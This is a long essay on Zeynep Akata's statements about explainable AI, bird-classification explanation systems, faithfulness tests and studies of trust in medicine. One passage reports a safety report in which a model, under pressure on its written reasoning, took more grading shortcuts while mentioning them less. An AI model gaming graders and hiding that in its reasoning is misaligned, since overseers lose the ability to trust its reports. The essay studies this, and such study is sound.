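# Zeynep Akata's public statements on trustworthy and explainable AI

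## Akata's career and the record of public statements

Zeynep Akata is a computer scientist who works on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Since January 2024 she has been a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the director of the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich, a research centre for health and the environment. Much of her work is on systems that recognise what is in a picture, and many of her public statements are about what information such a system should give its user besides the answer.

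An example from Akata's lectures introduces the basic terms. *Yeni Kavramları En Az Denetim ile Temsil Etme ve Açıklama* (Akata, 2020), the slides for a Turkish summer school on machine learning, presents a short conversation about a photograph of a bird. A user asks what type of bird it is, and the system answers that it is a cardinal. If the user can see the photograph and the answer but cannot readily follow how the system got from one to the other, the system is a black-box model. In Akata's example, the system adds that the bird is a cardinal because it is red, with a red beak and a black face. "Red beak" is an attribute, a nameable visible property that helps to tell one class from another. A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so it can relate the words "red beak" to part of the photograph. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data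 and then adapt to many tasks, which could include naming birds.

### From attributes to explanations

Akata studied at Trakya University in Turkey and at RWTH Aachen, and received a doctorate from the University of Grenoble in 2014 under Cordelia Schmid. (The dates here follow the curriculum vitae on the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning's *Zeynep Akata* page.) Conventional image classifiers need many labelled pictures of every class, and Akata's early research dealt with the lack of such pictures for rare classes.

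Attributes offered a way round this. Akata's slides, drawing on work by Lampert and colleagues from 2009, show a zebra and a whale as rows of ones and zeros, with one place for each attribute. The zebra is 1 0 1 1 0 1 and the whale 0 1 1 0 1 0. They share a 1 in only one place, because both have a tail. In 2013 Akata and colleagues built a classifier on such rows, which they called attribute label embedding. It computes a score for every pairing of an image *x* with a class *y*:

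F(x, y; W) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is a list of numbers that describes the image, φ(y) is the row of attributes for the class, and W is a table of weights that the system learns. During training, the system adjusts W whenever a wrong class scores higher than the right one or comes within a set margin of it. Afterwards, it picks the class with the highest score. The formula represents a class only by its attributes, so a researcher can add a new class by writing down its row of attributes, without any photographs. Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, gives the example of a system trained only on cats and dogs that can still recognise a zebra if someone has described one to it (*"ZukunftsWissen" Prize for computer scientist Zeynep Akata*, 2025).

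Akata reported in the 2020 slides that, on a standard collection of bird photographs, the method reached an accuracy of 62.8 per cent for species with training pictures but just 23.7 per cent for species for which it had only descriptions. Akata and colleagues later raised the latter figure to 63.2 per cent by generating artificial image features from the descriptions.

In 2014 Akata moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken to work with Bernt Schiele, and her work there turned to explanation around 2015. Authaler (2021) recorded her account of the change in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, a profile for the machine-learning cluster at the University of Tübingen. The group had been using attributes to improve its classifiers, but "they can be used as a means for explanation, too". Akata wanted to collect data and have a system write its explanations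 in ordinary language. During a conference break, she approached Trevor Darrell, a Berkeley professor and pioneer of the field whom she had never met, and said, "I have a data set and an idea, I need your help." She then spent half a year in Darrell's group.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) grants that a list of attributes can serve as an explanation of sorts, but explains why this is not enough. Experts have to annotate the attributes, which is expensive, and the list needs revising whenever a new class is added. Users also expect a sentence rather than a list. The team therefore trained its system on sentences, five for each of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The people who wrote them had only described the birds, without giving reasons for the species name, so the system had to learn to justify a classification from descriptions alone. In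 a 2016 interview for ECCV Daily's *Women in Computer Vision*, Akata still gave image classification as her general field and briefly mentioned the work with Hendricks as "the opposite problem" to generating pictures from text.

Explanation soon became central to Akata's work. In 2017 she became an assistant professor in Amsterdam and received a grant for explainable AI from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 2019 she received a Starting Grant from the European Research Council and became professor of Explainable Machine Learning in Tübingen. Akata told Authaler that giving a chair that name was "a bold move". She took up the Munich posts in 2024. In Helmholtz Munich's *Extending the Limits of Our Curiosity With the Help of Technological Tools*, an interview from late that year, Akata said that her entire research programme was on foundation models and that her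 institute was one of the few at Helmholtz Munich that do not serve a particular field of application.

### The recurring thesis

Akata has repeated one claim through all these moves, that clearly explaining to an end-user why a system classified something as it did "can be as important as the decision itself". The sentence opened the abstract of the 2016 paper, which Lisa Anne Hendricks wrote with Akata and four others, so it was a joint formulation before Akata adopted it for talks. Akata used it in *Representing and Explaining Novel Concepts With Minimal Supervision* while still in Amsterdam, then in *Explaining and Representing Novel Concepts With Minimal Supervision* in Tübingen in January 2020 (Akata, 2020) and in *Explainability in Deep Learning Through Communication* at a Cambridge seminar in November 2022 (Akata, 2022). *Interpretable Vision and Language Models* (Akata, 2024) added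 the word "visual", so that the sentence referred to a visual classification decision. Akata (2025) used the earlier wording again in a talk at SAP Labs outside Munich in March 2025.

The sentences after the thesis have changed more. Up to 2020, Akata next criticised existing systems for being "generally opaque" and giving no reasons. She wrote that the vision-language models of the time could describe a picture but did not pick out the properties that distinguish one class from another. By 2022 she had dropped this criticism, perhaps because the models had improved, and wrote instead that natural language is the best medium for an explanation and that communication works best when the speaker understands the listener's purpose. The 2025 abstract contains neither point and goes straight from the thesis to a list of research results.

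Taken literally, the thesis is modest. "Can be" leaves room for cases in which only the answer matters. The thesis covers only classification, a small part of what AI systems now do, and does not mention trust. Someone could accept it and still trust a black-box model with a good enough track record. The stronger view, that people can trust AI only if it explains itself, has to come from other parts of the record, where authorship matters a good deal.

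### Akata's words and other people's

Quoted speech is the most direct evidence, but there is little of it. Authaler's profile has the most quoted speech on explanation. The Helmholtz interview is longer but mostly about the new post, and its one remark on explanation is that Akata wants to make AI explainable so that it becomes "more easily accessible to the user". In May 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where Akata is a principal investigator, released a short research film. The accompanying text, MCML's *To Trust AI, We Need to Understand* (2026), has one two-sentence quotation, in which Akata compares a foundation model to a mirror of society. The rest of the text is the centre's summary.

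Talk abstracts and slides rank close behind. Akata wrote them and no journalist has selected from them, though an abstract is partly an advertisement and slides leave out most of what the speaker said. They can also contain errors. The slides for an award lecture, *Explainability in Deep Learning Through Communication* (Akata, 2023), list the bachelor's degree as 2014–2018, when Akata was already a postdoctoral researcher and then an assistant professor. The curriculum vitae lists it as 2008.

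It is harder to establish who wrote the description of Akata's European Research Council project, DEXIM (Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines). The description, CORDIS's *Making robots explain their actions*, is unsigned on the European Commission's research portal. Applicants for these grants normally write their own proposals, so its argument that opaque systems fail to win their users' trust is very probably Akata's, though the headline and short summary may be an editor's. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which covers the second half of 2023, repeats the argument almost unchanged but slightly weakens the proposal's claim that the results "will have direct consequences" for robotics and intelligent vehicles, changing "will have" to "can have."

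Press releases, profiles and event announcements are the weakest evidence of what Akata thinks. The Alfried Krupp Foundation's press office wrote in *Computer scientist Zeynep Akata Schulz receives the €1 million Alfried Krupp Prize* (2023) that explanations strengthen trust in AI, help users detect errors and contribute to responsible decisions, with possible uses in finance, healthcare and law. It quoted the chair of the foundation's board, not Akata. It also credited Akata with the vision of a "self-explanatory" AI that learns from minimal feedback, and TUM's *Prof. Dr. Zeynep Akata* has nearly the same phrase. Akata may have supplied it to both, or one press office may have copied it from the other.

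The publicity for Akata's keynote at a scientific imaging conference in Heidelberg in May 2024 shows how easily a reader can attribute a host's words to her. Heidelberg AI, a local group, advertised the talk to its members in *Interpretable Vision and Language Models* (2024). The announcement states that transparency is vital for building trust, particularly in healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. This statement is part of the host's introduction, but it looks like a summary of Akata's position because it appears under her name and photograph. Even the paragraph headed "Abstract" refers to "Professor Zeynep Akata" in the third person and ends by promising more information. The conference organisers published the abstract that Akata wrote in the first person. It contains the thesis about explaining decisions and outlines technical work, but does not mention trust, healthcare, finance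 or driving.

MCML's summary of the Helmholtz interview also differs from what Akata said in it. In *Zeynep Akata Selected as One of the 'Top 40 Under 40'* (2024), the centre's staff wrote that she was "emphasizing the need for transparency and reliability in AI decision-making". In the interview she barely mentions either, and talks about foundation models, collaboration and the pace of the field. Authaler's profile alternates between quotation and commentary within a paragraph, so the two are easy to confuse. The phrase "black boxes" is Authaler's, as is the claim that a system people can question could decisively increase their trust. Akata's own comment at that point is that such a system is "the closest we can get to human communication".

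Institutions regularly describe Akata as working to make AI trustworthy, but the word "trust" appears in none of the sentences that Authaler, Helmholtz Munich, MCML and ECCV Daily quoted, and in none of the five talk abstracts. It does appear in the DEXIM text and in the introduction to the 2016 paper, where Hendricks and colleagues, citing earlier research, wrote that users are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions. The headline of the 2026 film is a borderline case, because MCML put it after Akata's name and a colon but without quotation marks. Akata has therefore made the argument about trust as a co-author and, very probably, as a grant applicant, but it is poorly documented as a view Akata has expressed in speech.

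Two recordings could change that, but neither seems to have a public transcript. Beyza Ermis, a research scientist at Cohere For AI, talked with Akata in 2024 for Cohere Labs' *Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning via Communication*. In September 2025, the Leopoldina released a video interview about its prize, and Akata (2025) shared the video on the social network Bluesky.

In the quoted sentences and the abstracts, Akata does not discuss who is responsible for a wrong decision, or the danger that a user might accept one because the explanation is fluent. Akata does ask, at least once, whether an explanation matches what produced the decision. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts attributes and then derives the class from them, so its explanations should be reliable by design. Akata asked on Bluesky, "What if your CBM actually doesn't look at attributes" when it explains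 a classification? Akata and colleagues proposed to test this with realistic images of things that have unusual attributes.

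## What Akata counts as an explanation

Akata's question about whether a concept bottleneck model really uses the attributes given in its explanations concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Some of what she calls explanation is not meant to be faithful in this sense. "In principle, there are two types of explainability," she told Authaler in 2021, and named them introspection and "justification explanation".

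An introspective explanation comes from looking inside the model. The profile's example is an attention map, which colours each part of a picture by its influence on the result: red for the most influential region, then orange, then yellow. Authaler shows such maps for two systems that had to find the body parts of a mallard. The maps for the system that Akata and colleagues developed highlighted the right part every time, and that system's predictions were more precise than the other's. An attention map can expose a mistake, for instance if the red patch lies on a branch instead of the bird. But it shows only where the influence came from, so a red patch over the beak doesn't show whether the beak's colour or its shape made the difference.

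A justification explanation gives reasons that the user can check against the picture. Akata's example is again the cardinal. The system's answer mentions the bird's red beak and black face, with a box drawn around each feature, but doesn't describe any computation. Hendricks and colleagues made the same distinction in 2016, using the western grebe, a water bird. An introspective explanation would identify the bird as a grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation", while a justification would mention its red eyes. They chose to work on justifications because people who know nothing about computer vision can use them.

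Two years later, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which Akata co-wrote, called such sentences "rationalizations". The choice of word is frank, since a rationalization is ordinarily a reason that someone finds afterwards. Authaler writes that Akata aims "to disclose technical processes", a description that fits the attention map much better than the cardinal sentence.

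### Describing, defining and explaining

An explanation has to name a feature that distinguishes the species from others and is visible in the photograph. An accurate description may not meet the first condition. A captioning system might describe the grebe as a large bird with a white neck and a black back, in the water, but Hendricks and colleagues point out that this would fit a Laysan albatross equally well. A definition may not meet the second, because it lists what is typical of the species whatever the picture shows. Their definition of a downy woodpecker includes a red spot on the head, but one of their photographs shows a downy woodpecker without one. The grebe's red eye meets both conditions. Akata repeated them in the 2024 talk abstract, asking the decision maker to recognise "class-discriminative properties of the object that are present in the image".

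The slides for the 2023 Krupp lecture add three general demands, which Akata credits to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. An explanation should be broad, so that it justifies a range of observations. It should also be simple, meaning "concise for the communication partner", and contrastive, so that it separates two possible decisions. Akata illustrates contrast with a follow-up question that asks why the cardinal is not a vermilion flycatcher. Both birds are red, so repeating that this one is red would not help. The system answers that the bird lacks black wings.

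Lombrozo (2016), in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reviewed research on what people like in an explanation. Children and adults favour simple and broad explanations, and this preference affects what they come to believe, because looking for an explanation leads them towards hypotheses that allow a simple and broad one. Akata's slide turns these human preferences into dimensions for judging a machine's explanations, but none of the three requires the explanation to be true. People may therefore accept a false explanation because it is simple.

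### The systems behind the cardinal sentence

In the 2016 system, an image classifier first named the species of the bird in a photograph, and was right for 84 per cent of the test photographs. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation word by word, using the photograph, the species name and the words it had already written. The explanation was therefore based partly on a decision the system had already made.

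Hendricks and colleagues trained the language model to increase the sum of two quantities. In simplified form, the sum is:

log p(w | I, C) + λ p(C | w̃)

In the first term, w is a sentence that a person wrote about the image I, which shows a bird of species C. The term grows as the model becomes more likely to produce that sentence, which keeps its text close to what people see in such pictures. In the second term, w̃ is a sentence the model produced. A separate program guesses the species from this sentence alone, without the photograph, and the term is the probability it gives to the right species. The number λ sets the weight of this second term. "This is a white bird with grey wings" would score low because it fits many species. However, when given sentences that people had written, the program picked the right species out of 200 only 22 per cent of the time.

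The team compared the result with a description system, which used only the photograph, and a definition system, which used only the species name. On CIDEr, which measures how closely a sentence resembles those people wrote about the same photograph, the full system scored 56.7, the definition system 43.8 and the description system 42.0. Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences that these three systems and two partial versions of the full one produced for 91 photographs. They slightly preferred the full system, which had a mean rank of 2.78, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 3. The definition system came second with 2.92, even though it had not used the photograph.

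In another test that bears directly on faithfulness, the team gave the language model wrong species names. When told that a Baltimore oriole or a cliff swallow was a painted bunting, a brightly coloured songbird, the model mentioned colours that were not in the picture. The colours it gave for the oriole were close to the true ones, so the photograph had some influence. But the model could evidently draw reasons from the species name rather than the photograph, and the team did not test what the classifier had used to identify the species.

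Hendricks and colleagues took up part of this problem in 2018. If an attribute is common in a species, they wrote, a system may learn to cite it "without even looking at the image". Their remedy was grounding, which ties each phrase of the explanation to a part of the picture:

1. The 2016 system writes 100 candidate sentences about the photograph.
2. A rule-based program cuts each sentence into phrases, such as "red bird", "red beak" and "black face".
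3. A localisation model, trained on a different collection of pictures, draws a box around the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
4. Another model, the phrase-critic, turns the phrases, regions and scores into a single score for the sentence. The system discards sentences that read badly and shows the user the highest-scoring one that remains.

The phrase-critic is necessary because the scores from step 3 are not comparable. A correct match for "yellow belly" can score far lower than a correct match for "yellow eye", since a belly has less definite edges. To train the critic, the team took true sentences and falsified them by swapping attributes, for example by changing "red head" to "black head". For each pair of sentences the critic incurred a penalty of

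max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S is the score of a sentence. The penalty disappears only when the true sentence scores at least one point more than the false one. Akata (2020), in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, a set of tutorial slides, shows the critic at work on the cardinal. The sentence with "red beak" scores 2.05 and an otherwise identical one with "black beak" scores 1.02.

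Online workers checked the results on 2,000 photographs. Every phrase matched the picture in 61.97 per cent of the new system's sentences, against 52.10 per cent for the 2016 system. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures, 59.67 and 51.49.) The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.64 to 77.96 per cent. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described the beak as red. The boxes contained the right point on the bird 96 per cent of the time for beaks, but only 57 per cent of the time for eyes. On another team's collection of photo captions with planted errors, the critic scored 87 per cent at telling correct captions from incorrect ones, while the best earlier system scored 64 per cent.

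By 2018 standards, these were real improvements in how well the sentence fits the picture. But the critic receives no information about why the classifier chose the species, so it can reject a false reason but can't detect a true one that played no part in the decision.

The answers to "why not" questions have the same limit. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system finds the most similar photograph of a cormorant and lists that bird's attributes. It then picks the attribute that scores lowest in the user's photograph and says the bird doesn't have it, in this case a long flat bill. Hendricks and colleagues call these answers counterfactual. They gave examples but did not count how often the answers were right. They also did not test whether the classifier would have answered "cormorant" if the bill had been long and flat, which a faithful contrastive explanation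 would have to establish.

### Fitting the explanation to the listener

For Akata, whether a reason is good depends on what the listener can do with it. Akata's description of "simple" already mentions a communication partner, and the Krupp slides add fit with the listener as a separate requirement. Akata shows an answer about gravity that begins with dropping a toy or a ball, next to an answer about an eye injury that uses clinical vocabulary.

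Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, studied this with a guessing game between computer programs. A speaker and a listener both receive two photographs. The speaker chooses one as the target and names a single attribute, and the listener has to guess which photograph the speaker chose. For an attribute a, the listener calculates

z = φₐ(target) − φₐ(other)

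where φₐ is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a photograph shows the attribute. If the difference is smaller than the listener's threshold for that attribute, the listener guesses at random. If it is larger, a listener that understands the attribute picks the photograph with the higher value. A colour-blind listener has high thresholds for colours, and even above them it sometimes guesses at random, so "red beak" is of little use to it.

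The speaker starts without this information. After each round it receives +1 for a correct guess or −1 for a wrong one, and it keeps a running record to estimate how useful each attribute would be with that listener. Within 20 games, the better speakers identified the attributes a listener did not understand, at least five times faster than a speaker that tried attributes at random. In the example with colour-blind listeners, the speaker began with "brown back" and "rufous belly", the most distinctive attributes for anyone who could see them. By the tenth game it sometimes chose a spotted belly over orange legs. After 100 games it almost always named shapes or patterns.

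All the listeners were programs that followed a fixed rule, so the experiments do not show that a system can adapt to a person. One result suggests that people would be harder to adapt to. In most of the experiments, the speaker and the listeners used the same image-recognition network. When the team gave them different ones, the speaker still did better than chance, but its performance dropped sharply. Akata notes in the abstract of a workshop talk on the same work, *Modelling Conceptual Understanding Through Communication*, that humans and machines also differ in how they perceive.

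Tailoring an explanation to the listener can also make it less faithful to the classifier's decision. The speaker gets its reward when the listener guesses correctly, regardless of which attribute the speaker cites. Suppose a classifier has identified a bird by its red beak and the user is colour-blind. An explanation tailored to that user would cite the beak's shape, which the user can check but which played no part in the decision.

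### The comparison with a witness

Akata told Authaler that, to explain itself well, a system has to make "coherent statements and point to the correct attributes in the picture". She said testing it is "like questioning a witness in court" to find out whether the witness is consistent.

Consistency is worth checking because an explanation that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. But a consistent explanation can still be wrong, so users also need independent evidence. With Akata's system, they have the photograph in front of them and can see whether the beak is red.

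The comparison with a witness is imperfect because a witness usually testifies about an event outside the courtroom, whereas an explanation is supposed to account for the system's own decision. A closer parallel is an employer who rejects an applicant because of her surname but tells her it is because she lacks a certificate. She does lack it, and the employer will give the same answer each time she asks, so the stated reason is true, checkable and consistent, but it is not why she was rejected. The 2018 system can fail in the same way because it drafts 100 statements and selects the one that best matches the photograph. To find out whether a stated reason was the real one, someone has to change the thing it refers to and see whether the system's output changes.

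### Whether models use the attributes they name

Akata's group has run an experiment of that kind. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), with Akata as senior author and partly funded by the DEXIM grant, tested concept bottleneck models. These models derive the species from the attributes they report, so they seem at first to be safe from the employer's trick, but it was uncertain where the list of attributes comes from. Earlier evaluations had used only species that appeared in the training data. A model that recognised a blue jay as a whole and then filled in the standard blue jay list would have passed them without examining the crown.

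The remedy was to show the models a blue jay with a yellow crown. No such photographs exist, and image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay when asked for one. The team therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of an unspecified bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to generate. This type of generator predicts the noise in an image and removes it step by step. Wherever the two predictions were similar, the team averaged them, which steered the blue jay image towards a yellow crown. The team weakened this link as the images took shape and finally discarded the image of the unspecified bird.

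For each combination of species and attribute, the team made 500 images, used a separate vision-language model to check the new attribute, and kept the best 50. Human annotators then examined samples and removed unreliable combinations. That left 38,400 images, covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes in 768 combinations. The annotators judged 98.9 per cent of the attribute labels correct. In the original photo collection, the labels of individual photographs matched the standard list for the species only 57.5 per cent of the time.

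The table shows Bader and colleagues' main results, as percentages, for the 17 attributes covered by both the new images and the models' training.

| | Detects the new attribute | Does not report the replaced one | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard model, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
| Standard model, parts trained together | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 |
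| Separate model for each attribute | 0.39 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 79.4 |

The standard models were about 96 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, but they detected the new attribute less than half the time. About half the time, they still reported the attribute that the team had replaced. The concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by a list of numbers instead of a yes or no, detected the new attribute most often, but still less than 50 per cent of the time. The separate models look perfect at not reporting the old attribute, but they almost never detected the new one either, so they were probably answering "no" to nearly everything.

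Bader and colleagues concluded that the models infer attributes from the species they have recognised, instead of finding them in the image. That is the most natural reading of the first two models' results. Some of the failures may have occurred because the training photographs contained few unusual combinations and the test images were artificial, although people had no such trouble with the same images. The models do predict the species from the attributes, as described, but the attribute labelled "blue crown" may mean little more than "looks like a blue jay". An explanation can then be faithful to a real step in the calculation and still mislead anyone who takes its words literally.

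The team also tested six vision-language models that match pictures with phrases, including CLIP, on which many newer explanation methods rely. The models had to choose among all the options for a body part, so guessing would succeed 9.3 per cent of the time. They clearly used some information from the image, and the best of them identified the new attribute in 46.8 per cent of cases, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. But even the model least prone to choosing the replaced attribute did so 18.3 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. None of the six was a conversational model that writes out its reasoning at length, so the figures do not carry over to such models.

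Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on the wording of a conversational model's explanation, in this case its written reasoning. Cheng (2026) reproduced the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google looked for shortcuts, where the model got a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Over the course of training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

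The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. It also concerned reasoning that a model writes before its answer, whereas the bird systems wrote their sentences after the classifier had decided. But it shows that an explanation can become less faithful while appearing to improve. At first the written reasoning disclosed most of the shortcuts, but by the end it omitted more of them. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the decline. The training of the 2016 and 2018 bird systems rewarded sentences that resembled human writing, identified the species or matched the picture, but it did not reward sentences for reporting the classifier's actual grounds.

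## Whether explanations make AI worth trusting in medicine, driving and science

An explanation that leaves out a system's real grounds might still do some good if it helped people to trust the system when it is right. Trust is the main reason for explanation in the description of Akata's project DEXIM, which CORDIS published and Akata very probably wrote. The argument has four steps:

1. People can justify their decisions in words and point to the visible evidence for them.
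2. AI systems often seem opaque and cannot explain their decisions.
3. Such systems fail to win their users' trust.
4. A machine that users can trust and easily operate must therefore be able to explain.

According to the same text, explanations help people adapt to and control what is about to happen. It gives three examples. A patient could use explanations to monitor an illness. A self-driving car could warn its user of a critical state and work with her to prevent a wrong decision. A system that watches satellite images could give its evidence for a coming hurricane and so "save millions of lives".

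In all three cases, an explanation helps only if the warning is correct. Clear evidence might persuade doubtful residents to evacuate a town, but an equally convincing explanation of a false alarm would make them leave unnecessarily. In a car, the user may only have time for the warning itself.

The argument, if sound, also shows only that explanation is necessary for trust. The project summary says the work will strengthen users' trust, and Leopoldina similarly expects trust to increase as decisions become easier to understand. Both predictions depend on the separate claim that explanation produces trust. Even if both claims are true, the trust may not be deserved.

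Akata's slides for the 2023 Krupp lecture have two medical examples. In one, a user asks, "Am I healthy?" The system answers that the green regions of an eye image show enlarged veins, which may indicate diabetes. Like the cardinal sentence, this answer names a feature and marks its location. But few patients can tell whether a vein is enlarged or what that would mean, so the answer is harder for them to check than a statement that a beak is red.

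The other example is a scratched cornea. The system diagnoses an abrasion "based on clinical signs and symptoms", a phrase that would fit almost any diagnosis. When the user asks what causes it, the answer seems to be increased tearing and a lack of epithelium, the cornea's outer layer. Both are sensible signs of an abrasion, but neither is a cause, because tearing results from the scratch and the missing epithelium is the scratch itself. A doctor would notice the error, but a patient might well miss it.

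### People who explain and machines that do not

People often give reasons for their decisions only afterwards, and doctors can't put all of their clinical judgement into words. In Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, a collection of expert comments, the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch says that a doctor's head can be as much of a black box to a patient as a machine. He adds that, if in doubt, the patient would surely prefer the more reliable diagnosis to the more explainable one.

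The claim that AI systems cannot explain their decisions dates from 2019. It was too strong even then, because Akata and colleagues had already built systems that identified birds and wrote reasons for their answers. The claim still appeared in the project's 2023 report on CORDIS, although chatbots were by then giving fluent reasons to anyone who asked. Today's models do so routinely. Whether those reasons are faithful is still uncertain, but the question now is whether they help the people who read them.

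### Do people distrust systems that give no reasons?

Hospitals were using opaque systems when the project began. According to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019), Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston ran all of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep-learning model and gave the results to its radiologists. Babic and colleagues noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a substantial share of the AI-based medical devices cleared by the US regulator used black-box models. Opacity evidently did not keep these systems out of medicine, but their adoption does not show that doctors trusted them, since doctors can ignore a system that their hospital has bought.

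Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert measured trust directly in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019). They had some reason to expect that any explanation would increase trust, because Ellen Langer and colleagues had found in a 1978 experiment that people were more likely to grant a small request if it came with a reason, even an empty one.

Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave usable answers. Each participant played a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. They judged 15 tweets alone, then the same 15 again with a classifier's prediction on the screen. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw four highlighted words that had driven the prediction, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. To check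 that the two kinds of highlighting differed, the team gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original predictions at least 97 per cent of the time when given the words that had driven them, and 72 to 77 per cent of the time when given the random words.

The table shows the average trust that participants reported on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful explanation | Random explanation | No explanation |
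|---|---|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76 per cent | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 per cent | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most, and explanations did not increase reported trust in any group. With the best classifier, even truthful explanations lowered trust. Participants who saw no explanation also felt that they understood that classifier best, perhaps because nothing on the screen contradicted their idea of how it worked. With the middling classifier, random explanations reduced trust and truthful ones made no difference. This is somewhat encouraging for Akata, since people did not accept just any explanation. But the overall results are the opposite of what one would expect if people did not trust systems without explanations.

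Participants' behavior was less clear. The best classifier made so few mistakes that many participants never saw one. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), a longer account of the study, reports that 4 of the 14 people who saw a mistake and had truthful explanations changed a correct answer to match it, compared with 1 of 23 without an explanation. Papenmeier warns that such small groups cannot reliably show a difference. If the difference is real, truthful explanations made people report less trust but copy more of the classifier's mistakes.

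The study is limited in a more basic way as a test of Akata's view, because four highlighted words are a much poorer explanation than a sentence. Participants could also judge for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, whereas a patient who wants to know about diabetes needs more help.

### The comparison with medicines

Perhaps trust should depend on test results, whatever people feel about explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. On this view, a diagnostic system needs only to be carefully shown to work. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

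Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a system can be both tested and explained. They think complex AI tools are less like medicines than like X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand enough to control the ways the machine can fail. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues accept that some tools, such as software that speeds up image reconstruction, may need no explanation.

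The computer scientist Wojciech Samek gives a more concrete reply in an interview for Plattform Lernende Systeme, *Explainable AI*. Image classifiers that had scored well in tests recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in horse pictures. Testing them on pictures without the watermark would also have exposed the fault, but someone would first need a reason to suspect the watermark, which an explanation can provide.

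The same danger arose in medicine when Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other people. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered them. A defender of testing could fairly answer that nobody had validated the network for that decision, but someone had to see what it had learned about asthma to know that the difference between predicting deaths and assigning care mattered.

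These replies make a good case for giving explanations to developers and researchers, who can compare many predictions and run further tests. They make a much weaker case for giving them to a patient or doctor who has one prediction and one explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing methods are unlikely to create justified trust in decisions about individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition.

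Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the system has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. A blood glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. Most of Akata's work is on images, where the objection is strongest. Her answer is to put the meaning into words, such as "enlarged veins". That would work if the words reliably named what the system had used, but the experiments with altered birds give reason to doubt that they do.

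Ghassemi proposes using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. The text for Akata's 2026 film is closer to this proposal than to the DEXIM argument. MCML opens the text by asking how AI can be transparent enough for people to trust it with decisions about their health, but answers with what developers should do with explanations, not what users should read. How much explanation a system needs may also depend on who makes the final decision. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

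### Trust and appropriate reliance

More trust is an improvement only if people trust the right answers. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can make people trust a system more but rely on it less appropriately.

Here is an invented example. A system advises a doctor on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, these figures rise to 90 and 60 per cent. The changes are:

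extra right advice accepted = 80 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 8

extra wrong advice accepted = 20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6

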